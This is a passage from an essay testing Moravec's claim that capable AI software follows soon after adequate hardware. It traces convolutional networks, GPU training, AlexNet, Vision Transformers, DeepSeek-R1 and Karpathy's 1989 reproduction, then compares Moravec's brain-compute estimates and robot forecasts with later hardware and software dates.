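LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988 and developed a convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. Such a network slides a small filter, perhaps five pixels by five, across the image. The filter uses the same 25 weights at every position, so if it learns to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. By comparison, connecting every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to 1,000 neurons takes 784,000 weights. LeCun's group trained a network with fewer than 10,000 weights on 7,291 images of digits from zip codes. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 5 percent of the test digits.

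Moravec's account of character recognition linked learning programs to machines of more than 100 MIPS but didn't say when the methods were invented. LeCun's network dates from 1989, when widely available computers had only just reached about 10 MIPS by Moravec's estimate. The idea was useful almost at once, and by the late 1990s a system from LeCun's team was reading between 10 and 20 percent of the bank checks in the United States.

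Most researchers nevertheless lost interest in neural networks in the mid-1990s. LeCun attributes this partly to slow computers. A typical research workstation performed 10 million floating-point operations a second and took weeks to train a simple convolutional network. He also cites the shortage of large labeled datasets before the internet, the work of writing the software from scratch, and many institutions' reluctance to share code. According to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, other researchers mocked neural networks, and LeCun stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002.

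### Graphics processors, 2009 and 2010

Manufacturers designed graphics processors to draw the images in video games, which means doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple multiplications that can run at the same time. But until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics processor for anything else had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

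Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a graphics card to train deep belief networks, which learn from unlabeled examples one layer at a time. A layer computes a response to an example, then produces an approximate copy of the example from that response. The training program adjusts the weights to make the copy more like the original. Once a layer is trained, its responses become the examples for the next layer.

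Hinton and his colleagues introduced this way of building a network in 2006. The published networks that Raina and colleagues surveyed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. Raina's team wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken an ordinary processor several weeks. The graphics card did it in about a day. For a model with 45 million weights, the card took 29 minutes to work through a million examples, while a dual-core processor took more than a day.

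These measurements of speed do not show that the larger networks recognized anything better. But Raina and colleagues also cited earlier work on a related method, sparse coding, in which a highly selective kind of response appeared only when the model was large. A researcher who could run only small models would never have seen it, as the floor claim predicts.

A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, dropped layer-by-layer learning. They used plain networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and trained them with ordinary backpropagation. Most specialists had given up on deep networks of this kind. In the two-weight example, the sensitivity of the first weight depended on the second. With ten more layers, that sensitivity depends on a product of ten factors. If each factor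 is one half, the product is about a thousandth, and the early layers receive almost no correction. Cireşan and colleagues suspected that such networks could learn and only needed longer training.

They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. At the start of each pass through the training set, their program rotated, stretched and bent the digits slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280, the same model of card Raina and colleagues had used, and misread 35 of the test digits.

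The previous best methods, all more complicated, had misread 39 and 40 digits. A difference of four or five in 10,000 could easily be luck. The comparison with earlier plain networks is much more convincing, because a network with one layer of 800 neurons had misread 70 in 2003. In a 2011 follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues combined several plain networks and reduced the errors to 31.

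Very little had changed except the hardware. Backpropagation was decades old, the MNIST training digits dated from 1998, and other researchers had published the method for distorting them in 2003. Cireşan and colleagues found that their graphics card trained networks 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so training the best network on an ordinary processor would have taken about six months. They estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST. At that speed, the training would have taken about ten years.

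The result also supports the crude-program claim, because a faster chip made it unnecessary to train a digit-reading network one layer at a time. That method was an ingenious way around the difficulty of training deep networks, and LeCun credits it with reviving interest in them by 2007.

### AlexNet, 2012

The ImageNet contest of 2012 was a far harder test, because programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, in Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, built the winning convolutional network, now called AlexNet. Each training run took a week on two graphics cards. A program failed on a photograph if all five of its guesses were wrong, and AlexNet's failure rate was about ten percentage points lower than its rivals'. Within two years, almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

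The 1989 workstations could read digits, but similar machines could not have trained AlexNet. LeCun describes the graphics processors behind the revival as teraflop-class, meaning they could perform about a trillion floating-point operations a second. That is 100,000 times the speed of his typical research workstation of the 1990s. At these peak rates, one week's work for a single card would have taken one workstation about 1,900 years, or a thousand workstations running in parallel with no loss of efficiency almost two years.

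AlexNet also needed data that nobody had in 1989. ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labeled training photographs, about 1,300 for each category. A network with many weights can memorize a small collection without learning anything useful about new images. Cireşan and colleagues avoided this by training on distorted copies of their digits, but distorting a photograph of a cat does not show what other cats look like. People had to supply those examples, as they had supplied the recordings for Sphinx II.

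The methods had also improved. AlexNet used neurons that pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones. Their slope for positive signals is 1, so they don't shrink the corrections traveling back to the early layers. It also used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. LeCun attributes the new records to improved methods, larger datasets and cheap graphics processors, and says that free software then allowed others to reproduce them. Jeffrey Dean, a senior researcher at Google, credits both specialized hardware and open-source software for the decade of progress that followed.

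Krizhevsky was not the first to run convolutional networks on graphics processors, and LeCun complains that the computer vision community had largely ignored earlier successes. Some of the delay before 2012 therefore happened because researchers had the evidence and did not act on it.

### Methods that look poor when they are small

In 2020, Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer. It uses the Transformer, a network design that Google had published in 2017 for translating text. The program cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. For each patch, it scores how relevant every other patch is and combines information from all of them according to those scores.

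A convolutional network assumes that neighboring pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. A Vision Transformer makes little use of either assumption, so it has to learn these patterns from examples. When researchers trained both on smaller datasets, the Vision Transformer did worse, but it did better when they trained both on hundreds of millions of images. Anyone limited to the smaller datasets would have had sound experimental evidence for the wrong conclusion that the convolutional network was the better design. Researchers have found similar reversals with language models.

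The Chinese company DeepSeek reported something comparable in 2025 about teaching language models to reason. Its model, DeepSeek-R1, learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. DeepSeek started with a model already trained on a vast amount of text and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the training program adjusted the weights to make the successful kinds of solution more likely. An experimental version was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Nobody showed it how to reason, yet its solutions grew longer and it began to check and revise its own work.

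DeepSeek had first tried this on smaller models and seen no meaningful improvement on hard mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, a smaller model learned more by imitating the large model's solutions than from its own reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the method can only strengthen abilities that a model already shows occasionally. If a model makes sixteen attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will get no correct answer, and so no useful reward, on 98 percent of problems. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, it will get at least one correct answer on about 81 percent of them.

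Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but an experiment of this kind would have failed in the 1990s because no model was good enough to start from. Making such a model took the Transformer and much of the text on the internet, as well as enormous computing power.

### Discovery, vindication and mistaken rejection

The table sets out the cases by date.

| Method | Published | Hardware then | Shown to work | Hardware by that time | What else had changed |
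|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks for digits | 1989 | workstation, 3 days | 1989 | the same | labeled zip codes |
| Large deep belief networks | 2006 | ordinary processors, weeks | 2009, for speed only | one graphics card, about a day | CUDA |
| Plain deep networks for digits | 1980s | far too slow | 2010 | one graphics card, 5 days | bent training images |
| Convolutional networks for photographs | 1989 | far too slow | 2012 | two graphics cards, about a week | ImageNet, new neurons, dropout |
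| Transformers for images | 2017, for text | graphics cards | 2020 | Google's AI chips | much larger image datasets |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | decades earlier | far too slow | 2025 | data center of AI chips | language models trained on vast amounts of text |

AlexNet clearly vindicated its central method, which LeCun had published 23 years earlier and used successfully on digits. With enough computing power and the right data, the method could do much more. Researchers had also mistakenly rejected plain deep networks. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a test of very large ones because such networks had seemed to work no better than shallow ones. That impression came from experiments that were too small or too short.

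DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to discovery. Its developers used an old principle, but the way large models learned to check their work was a new finding that nobody could have made on smaller machines. The Vision Transformer is similar, since its designers took the network from text processing and needed large experiments to learn that it was worth using for images. The eight months of trials behind AlexNet also count as discovery on a smaller scale, because they produced many of the settings and tricks that made the network win.

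The cases of vindication support the floor claim because they show that good methods can look useless on slow machines. They do little for the trials claim, because the inventors of backpropagation and convolution had very little computing power by later standards. In *Deep Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates many more of the field's ideas to a single year, 1990–91, in his own laboratory in Munich. He is claiming credit for himself and his team, but if he is even partly right, a small group produced ideas faster than it could test them on its slow machines.

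When a method is already published, researchers can apply it as soon as the hardware allows. Graphics cards became easy to program in 2007, and the results of Raina and colleagues, Cireşan and colleagues, and Krizhevsky followed two, three and five years later. Earlier forecasters lacked measurements like these, and the delays are short enough to fit Moravec's argument. But these were delays in reviving known methods, so we can use them to estimate how long human-level AI will take after the hardware arrives only if somebody has already published the methods it requires.

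McCarthy could therefore accept the history of AlexNet and still say that intelligence needs new ideas. But if Hooker's dates are correct, he was too pessimistic about the ideas of his own time, because the learning rule behind most of today's AI already existed when he wrote his comments in 1976. Moravec did not point to it either, and the known solutions he had in mind were brute-force programs. Neither man seems to have suspected that an obscure rule for adjusting weights would matter so much.

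The history of deep learning is also a biased sample, because historians write about the old ideas that worked once computers became fast enough. Researchers must have retried many others that still failed, but few people publish such failures. Without knowing how many there were, we can't say how likely an untested idea is to succeed once computers are fast enough to test it.

Ideas that researchers wrongly rejected because their computers were too slow give Moravec's reply better support. Besides delaying success, slow computers can produce misleading evidence that sends researchers off to work on something else for years. Faster computers correct such mistakes only if someone repeats the experiment. Researchers have little reason to retry a rejected idea each time computers improve, so the delay may be longer than it was for methods that people still believed in.

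### What a 1989 workstation could have run

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested how much later ideas would have improved LeCun's 1989 digit network. He reproduced the network from its published description and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast as the original workstation. The original images appear to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

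Karpathy then kept the same training digits and about the same network size, and added methods from the following 33 years. The times in the table are how long the 1989 workstation would have needed.

| Cumulative change | Test errors | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original | 82 | 3 days |
| A different measure of error during training | 87 | 3 days |
| A newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 | 3 days |
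| Shifting training images by up to one pixel | 43 | about 8 days |
| Dropout and simpler neurons | 32 | almost 12 days |

The small rise and fall in the second and third steps could be chance, but the overall reduction of about 60 percent is much too large for that. It required four times as much training time but no better hardware. Karpathy's experiment is therefore strong evidence against the view that progress had to wait for faster machines, since people in 1989 could have run all these improvements but did not know about them.

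He measured the effect of more data separately from this gain. With the original methods and 50,000 training digits instead of 7,291, the network made 54 errors. That run went through the digits 100 times and would have taken the 1989 workstation about three months. Combining the new methods with the additional data reduced the errors to 24. For this small task, later ideas helped more than a sevenfold increase in data did, and they required far less computing.

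Karpathy ran out of improvements soon afterward. Other modern techniques help mainly in much larger networks, and a tiny Vision Transformer did worse than the convolutional network of about the same size. He concluded that further progress would have required a larger network, and that the computer would eventually have held back a time traveler to 1989. His experiment refutes the floor claim for better digit reading but does not refute it for AlexNet.

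Karpathy's result is weaker evidence about the trials claim than it seems, because he knew in advance which ideas were likely to work. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many that didn't. If there had been thirty plausible changes and each had needed a twelve-day test, one workstation would have taken about a year to test them all, while Karpathy's laptop would have taken three hours. So although the improvements could have run on old machines, researchers might have discovered them sooner with faster ones.

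That defense works well for dropout, which few people would think of, but poorly for shifting the images by one pixel. The shift is easy to program and produced the largest single gain, and one test of about eight days would have shown its value. Karpathy was unsure whether the technique was known at the time, but he found no mention of it in the 1989 paper.

Cireşan and colleagues' results show a similar missed opportunity. Their smallest network, with two hidden layers and 1.3 million weights, misread 49 test digits, compared with 70 for the best earlier plain network. It trained for 23.4 hours on the graphics card. An ordinary processor, at a fortieth of the speed, would have needed 39 days. That is inconvenient but feasible for any laboratory, yet nobody seems to have thought it worth the wait. Cheap computing helped here by shortening an experiment that most experts expected to fail.

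### Chips that suit some ideas better than others

A chip can speed up one method enormously and another hardly at all. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea may therefore win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

She attributes the long neglect of deep networks to the available hardware and programming languages. An ordinary processor handles instructions more or less one after another and keeps fetching data from memory through a narrow channel. That suited the symbolic AI of the time, in which programs applied logical rules to stored facts. Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn, suited it too. Training a deep network means multiplying large tables of numbers, a task for which these processors were badly suited. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that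 learned to recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Graphics processors became useful for neural networks by a lucky accident, since their makers had designed them for games. Deliberate attempts to build chips for neural networks had failed. In the early 1990s, LeCun's group at Bell Laboratories had a chip that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations and read zip codes with similar accuracy. It came close to commercial use, but the company eventually chose software on more ordinary chips. LeCun concluded from such failures that "specialized hardware does not enable new methods", because researchers looking for new designs need machines they can easily reprogram.

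Hooker fears that AI chips now pose this problem on a larger scale. Her example is the capsule network, which groups neurons so that they can represent an object's orientation and how its parts fit together. Convolutional networks are weak at both. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but very badly on graphics processors and other chips optimized for multiplying tables of numbers. Researchers who want to develop them have to give up most of the speed that others get from these chips.

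This weakens the third premise of the reply, that more tests lead to working programs sooner. Suppose a new chip makes experiments with standard networks 100 times cheaper and experiments with an unusual design only twice as cheap. Researchers can afford many more trials in total, but the cost of studying the unusual design relative to standard networks has risen 50-fold. The new chip speeds up the search if the missing ideas resemble existing methods, but it may draw researchers away from those ideas if they don't.

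It is hard to tell whether capsule networks failed because the chips suit them badly or because they are not very good. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Transformers consist largely of the multiplications that AI chips do best, so their success fits her explanation as well as it fits the view that they are simply better. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trials, however long they took, but few laboratories would pay for that.

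### Who finds the simple methods?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton draws a more optimistic lesson from the same history. He argues that general methods that use growing computing power, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in people's knowledge of a subject. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton thinks that most researchers work as if the available computing will stay constant, although it grows enormously over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Building in human knowledge then gives quicker results, so researchers do that and neglect methods that will work better later. This helps explain why adequate hardware can be available for years before anyone uses it well. It also means that the reward claim may count against Moravec's reply, if careers depend on results within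 the life of one project.

He also wants programs to make their own discoveries instead of containing ours. Computer vision researchers used to design by hand the features a program looked for, such as edges. AlexNet learned its features from photographs, much as the later character-recognition programs had learned typestyles, so some of the search that researchers had done themselves now happened during training.

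But people still had to find the learning methods. Sutton writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", without saying how long it should take to find one. He notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution and certain kinds of invariance. People came up with those ideas, and also with the Transformer, which relies on them less.

Samuel Albanie, a former computer vision researcher at Oxford who now works on evaluating AI systems, applies Sutton's lesson to Moravec in "The Compute Theory of Everything", the first part of his essay *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025). He describes spending months designing specialized networks at Oxford. In early 2021, a simple system beat his approach because its developers had used far more computing power to train it. He then read Moravec's 1976 essay and decided that it had been right. He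 expects AI to keep improving rapidly because much larger computing clusters are due in the next few years.

Albanie's experience is good evidence for the crude-program claim, since it comes from someone who had strong reason to hope the claim was false. It is much weaker evidence about discovery, because he does not say how the developers of the winning system found it, or how many other simple systems failed to improve when given more computing power. He relies mainly on Moravec's observation that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers' hardware does. That could be true even if faster hardware did nothing to help researchers find ideas, provided that enough good ideas already existed.

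New Savanna's short reply, *The compute theory of everything* (2026), accepts that AI needs enough computing power but argues that more of it will not fully overcome the limits of language models' design. It proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods. If that is right, the next advance depends on an idea that may run poorly on current chips, and the quick revival of convolutional networks after 2007 is a poor guide to how long that advance will take.

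## Did capable software arrive soon after the hardware Moravec specified?

Researchers revived convolutional networks within five years of getting programmable graphics cards, but Moravec was forecasting human-level machines. In 1998 he specified that such a machine would need a computer running at 100 million MIPS. We can therefore count the years from when computers reached that speed to when capable programs appeared. Depending on which computer we count from, the programs appeared anywhere from about two decades after the computer to some time before it.

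### From the retina to the brain

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that a program needs 1,000 MIPS to match the retina, which performs a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS.

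In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called this "a risky extrapolation", and his measurements support it only loosely. He described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. If it covered a full square centimeter, a brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters would have only 30,000 times its volume.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS, had roughly matched Kasparov with a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. A tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, and would have implied that the brain runs at 30 million or 900 million MIPS.

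### Dates that kept moving

| Forecast | Operations per second needed | Hardware | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 10¹² | $1 million of small computers | 1986 |
| *Mind Children*, his 1988 book | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | personal computer | about 2030 |
| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | largest supercomputers | by about 2008 |
| 1998 paper | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
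| Preface to his 1998 book | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2038 |

*Mind Children* gives a price of $1,000 for the personal computer, but Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, remembered it as $10,000.

Between 1976 and 1998, Moravec's predicted date for an affordable machine slipped by at least 34 years. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold, but that accounts for only about thirteen years of the delay if computing power doubles every two years. He had also been far too optimistic about prices. In 1990 a million dollars bought about 1,000 MIPS, a thousandth of what he had forecast for 1986. Since the hardware did not arrive, we can't use the 1976 forecast to test whether software would have followed it.

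Moravec's later hardware forecasts were much more accurate. By his account, several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, so Yudkowsky's date of 2008 for that speed is several years too late. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers.

Moravec expected capable software to arrive almost as soon as the hardware. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson and other readers, he wrote that he was "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", which is at the early end of his range of dates for cheap hardware.

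### The largest supercomputer

One hundred million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but supercomputer makers report speed in floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s). The conversion is rough because a single instruction can perform anywhere from zero to many floating-point operations. Moravec rated the best machines of 1998 at both "a few million MIPS" and a trillion calculations a second, though the first figure is several times the second. The comparisons below count one instruction as one FLOP.

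IBM's BlueGene/L reached 135 trillion FLOP/s in March 2005, a little above Moravec's figure, according to *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005). By November it had doubled in size and reached 280.6 trillion. No other machine had passed 100 trillion, according to *November 2005* (2005), TOP500's ranking of the fastest supercomputers. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described BlueGene/L as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, which is what Moravec's estimate implies.

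OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that made conversation with a computer commonplace, in November 2022, about seventeen years after BlueGene/L passed the computing power Moravec specified. But BlueGene/L's job was to help maintain the American nuclear weapons stockpile, and AI researchers had to wait for cheaper machines, as Moravec had expected. The seventeen-year gap is therefore a poor measure of how quickly they find programs once they have the hardware, and only weak evidence against his reply.

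### A thousand dollars of hardware

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a review of estimates of the brain's computing power, reports that by 2020 a V100 graphics processor cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Moravec had put the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS. If one of those cost about $1,000, computing power per dollar grew roughly 100,000-fold in 23 years, doubling about every seventeen months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in about 2025. Gaming cards cost less than data-center cards with similar chips, so the date may be a few years earlier. Either date falls in the 2020s, as Moravec forecast.

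Moravec also specified memory, allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 million megabytes in total. In 2026, $1,000 buys far less fast memory than that, so the forecast has come true only for speed.

By this count, ChatGPT arrived about three years before the hardware Moravec specified. But it ran in data centers on equipment that cost far more than $1,000, so its early arrival does not show that the software was ready for cheap machines.

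A graphics processor is also a specialized chip, and if specialized chips count, the starting date is much earlier. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, guessed that reprogrammable chips could add Deep Blue's power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming. Deep Blue had only a thirtieth of the power Moravec called for, but thirty such sets of chips would have cost less than $180,000. If Clemmensen was right, programmers took at least 24 years to make good use of hardware that a laboratory could have bought in 1998. Moravec answered that the advantage of special chips might be brief, because ordinary processors soon caught up.

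### Running a program and finding one

All these dates refer to the speed needed to run an intelligent program, and training one takes far more computation. A machine that meets Moravec's specification of 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. It would need between 3,200 and 16,000 years to perform the 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4o. BlueGene/L, at its November 2005 speed, would have needed at least 1,100 years. These figures exclude the experiments needed to find out what to train.

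Some of the delay that looks like slow progress in software was therefore due to slow hardware. Suppose a laboratory had a 10¹⁴ machine in 2005, knew exactly how to build GPT-4o, and kept replacing the machine so that its speed doubled every year. It would still have needed at least eleven years, completing 10²⁵ operations in 2016 and 5 × 10²⁵ in 2018. If the speed had doubled every two years, the laboratory would have finished between 2025 and 2030.

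Moravec partly foresaw this. He expected robot makers to train their programs on big factory computers, "maybe supercomputers with 1,000 times the power" of the computer inside a robot, and then copy the results into every robot. For a human-level robot, the factory computer would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. He did not say how long the training would take, but he noted that developers had spent months or years training the text and speech programs of 1998. A 10¹⁷ machine would need just over three years to match the lower estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4o.

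This remark gives a fairer starting date than GPT-4o's own training compute does. We know how much computing GPT-4o took only because it worked, so a count that starts when developers could afford that amount is almost bound to be short. Moravec named his factor of 1,000 more than twenty years in advance. At Carlsmith's price, a thousand V100s would have cost about $10 million in 2020, excluding buildings, networks and electricity. Large companies could easily have afforded that, and they could also have afforded to train GPT-4o itself. At a quarter of peak speed, doing 10²⁵ FLOP in one year would have taken about 12,700 V100s, costing $127 million.

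The table counts the years from each starting date to AlexNet, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1.

| Starting date | AlexNet, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2022 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ (2005) | 7 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| About $10 million buys 10¹⁷ for training (2020 at the latest) | before the hardware | 2 years or more | 5 years or more |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ (about 2025) | 13 years before | 3 years before | same year |

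The training count is the most useful of these because it starts with a machine that AI companies could buy and that was powerful enough to train a large model. It supports Moravec's reply well, but 2020 is only the latest possible date for that machine. If companies could have afforded it several years earlier, the delay before capable software arrived was that much longer.

### What is still missing in 2026

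None of the programs in the table is the humanlike machine that Moravec forecast. He estimated that 100 million MIPS would match overall human behavior, including everyday seeing, moving and reasoning. By October 2026, language models can converse on almost any subject, write large programs and solve mathematical problems that defeat most mathematicians. At these tasks they meet or exceed what Moravec meant by human reasoning. But people still decide what most of them work on and check much of what they produce, and no robot can do ordinary housework as a person does.

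The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec predicted. In the preface to his 1998 book, he expected four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with a lizard's sense of space, then a mouse's adaptability, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning. He matched each generation to the computing power of the animal's brain. But programs learned to reason in words while robots were still struggling with the earlier stages, so the brain's computing power has been a poor guide to which abilities would come first.

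Software with full human ability has not arrived, so the delay is still growing. It is already 21 years measured from the largest supercomputer and at least six from the affordable training machine. Legg forecasts AI with the full range of human thought three to six years after 2028. If he is right, the delay will be 26 to 29 years from the supercomputer, 11 to 14 from the training machine and 6 to 9 from the $1,000 computer. Six to nine years is arguably "soon", but Moravec allowed for almost no delay, and Legg's forecast doesn't cover a robot's ability to move and handle things.

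### Was the match of dates luck?

Moravec forecast in 1998 that cheap hardware would match the human brain in the 2020s, and AI became widely useful in that decade. How much credit he deserves depends on how easily his estimate of the brain's computing power could have come out differently.

Sandberg raised the problem in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and others. He thought the retina was an uncertain guide because it is a thin, highly specialized sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure.

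Sandberg's other method gave a higher number. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns, small groups of neurons that he treated as single units. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10¹⁰ MIPS. But he started with 30 billion cells in columns of 100, which makes 3 × 10⁸ columns, and rounded that down to 10⁸. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the answer would be nine times higher without the rounding.

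Moravec replied that volume is a better basis than neuron count, since evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones. He also objected to counting signals, because the same number of signals can do very different amounts of useful work. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low.

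Later work has not settled the question. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's allowance, though they may use more computation than necessary. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and scaling up the neural networks' figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. Other methods widen the range, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

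If $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2025 and computing power per dollar doubles every seventeen months, then $1,000 would have bought the low end of Carlsmith's retina-based range, 10¹² FLOP/s, in about 2016 and will buy the high end, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, in about 2053. A forecaster who picked a power of ten at random from that range would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of landing in any particular decade near the middle of this period. Moravec's success is therefore mild evidence for his method, because luck explains it nearly as well.

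He was also right partly because companies spent more than he expected. In 1998 David Villa, another commenter, asked why nobody should invest $20 million in a supercomputer for AI. Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions at least, that too few people saw a need for it, and that spending more gave "merely linear increases" in computing power, whereas waiting gave exponential ones. He hoped that mass-market robots would eventually attract much more investment. The investment came even though the robots did not, and by 2024 OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on research computing, 250 times the sum Villa had mentioned. At a doubling every seventeen months, the computing power that a given sum buys takes eleven years to grow 250-fold. If OpenAI needed all that computing, a laboratory limited to $20 million a year would have had to wait until about 2035 to build the same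 models by the same methods.

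## Why did cheap computing not quickly produce capable robots?

Moravec, a roboticist, expected robots to lead the way to human-level machines. By 2026 a robot could use a computer thousands of times faster than the one he had thought sufficient for simple housework, yet no robot could reliably do the laundry. Robotics is therefore a harder case for his reply than deep learning, because the software lagged even though the hardware he called for was available on time.

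### Why Moravec expected robots to come first

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, concluded that perceiving and moving are far harder than reasoning, and that people find reasoning difficult only because they evolved it recently. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from people who built machines that had to see and move.

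Moravec gave a commercial reason in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. The user of a desktop computer can handle the hard parts of a problem by typing in facts about the world and acting on the results. A robot has to handle them itself, so "the hard parts are front and center". Better vision would make robots easier to sell, though desktop programs could manage without it, so he hoped robot sales would pay for much of AI's experimentation.

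The computer's dependence on people, which Moravec treated as a handicap, turned out to favor software. People had already seen and handled things and written down much of what they learned, so developers could train language models on this enormous supply of text without solving perception first.

### Four generations of robots

The table lists Moravec's four generations of robots, with dates from his 1991 essay and speeds from his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots*. The last column starts from the article's example of a $1,600 laptop that ran at just over 500 MIPS. The assumed growth rate is a doubling of computing power per dollar every seventeen months, the average pace between 1997 and 2020.

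| Generation | New ability | Expected dates | Speed needed | When $1,600 bought that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a lizard | carries out programmed chores | 2000–2010 | 5,000 MIPS | about 2004 |
| Second, like a mouse | learns from success and failure | 2010–2020 | 100,000 MIPS | about 2010 |
| Third, like a monkey | rehearses jobs in simulation | 2020–2030 | 5 million MIPS | about 2018 |
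| Fourth, like a human | reasons | 2030–2040 | 100 million MIPS | about 2024 |

The later dates in the last column depend on graphics processors, so they could be several years off. Even so, the hardware for each generation was available by about the start of its period.

In 1991 Moravec expected first-generation robots to clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. By 1999 he had reduced the list to simple chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage, which he expected robots to do by 2010. Robot vacuum cleaners reached homes before then, but no household robot of 2010 could do the rest of the list.

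Moravec expected second-generation robots to learn on the job. If a robot banged its elbow while chopping beef, a "pain" program would make it less likely to use that arm in the same place again. During the 2010s robots did learn by trial and reward, but mostly in laboratories and one skill at a time. He expected third-generation robots to practice a job in simulation first. OpenAI trained a robot hand this way in 2018, two years before that generation was due, although the simulation ran in a data center and taught a single skill. Language models, which have no bodies, learned to reason years before 2030, the date he gave for robots that reason. The methods on Moravec's list therefore arrived on time or early, but the useful general-purpose robot, which he expected first, has not yet arrived.

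### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

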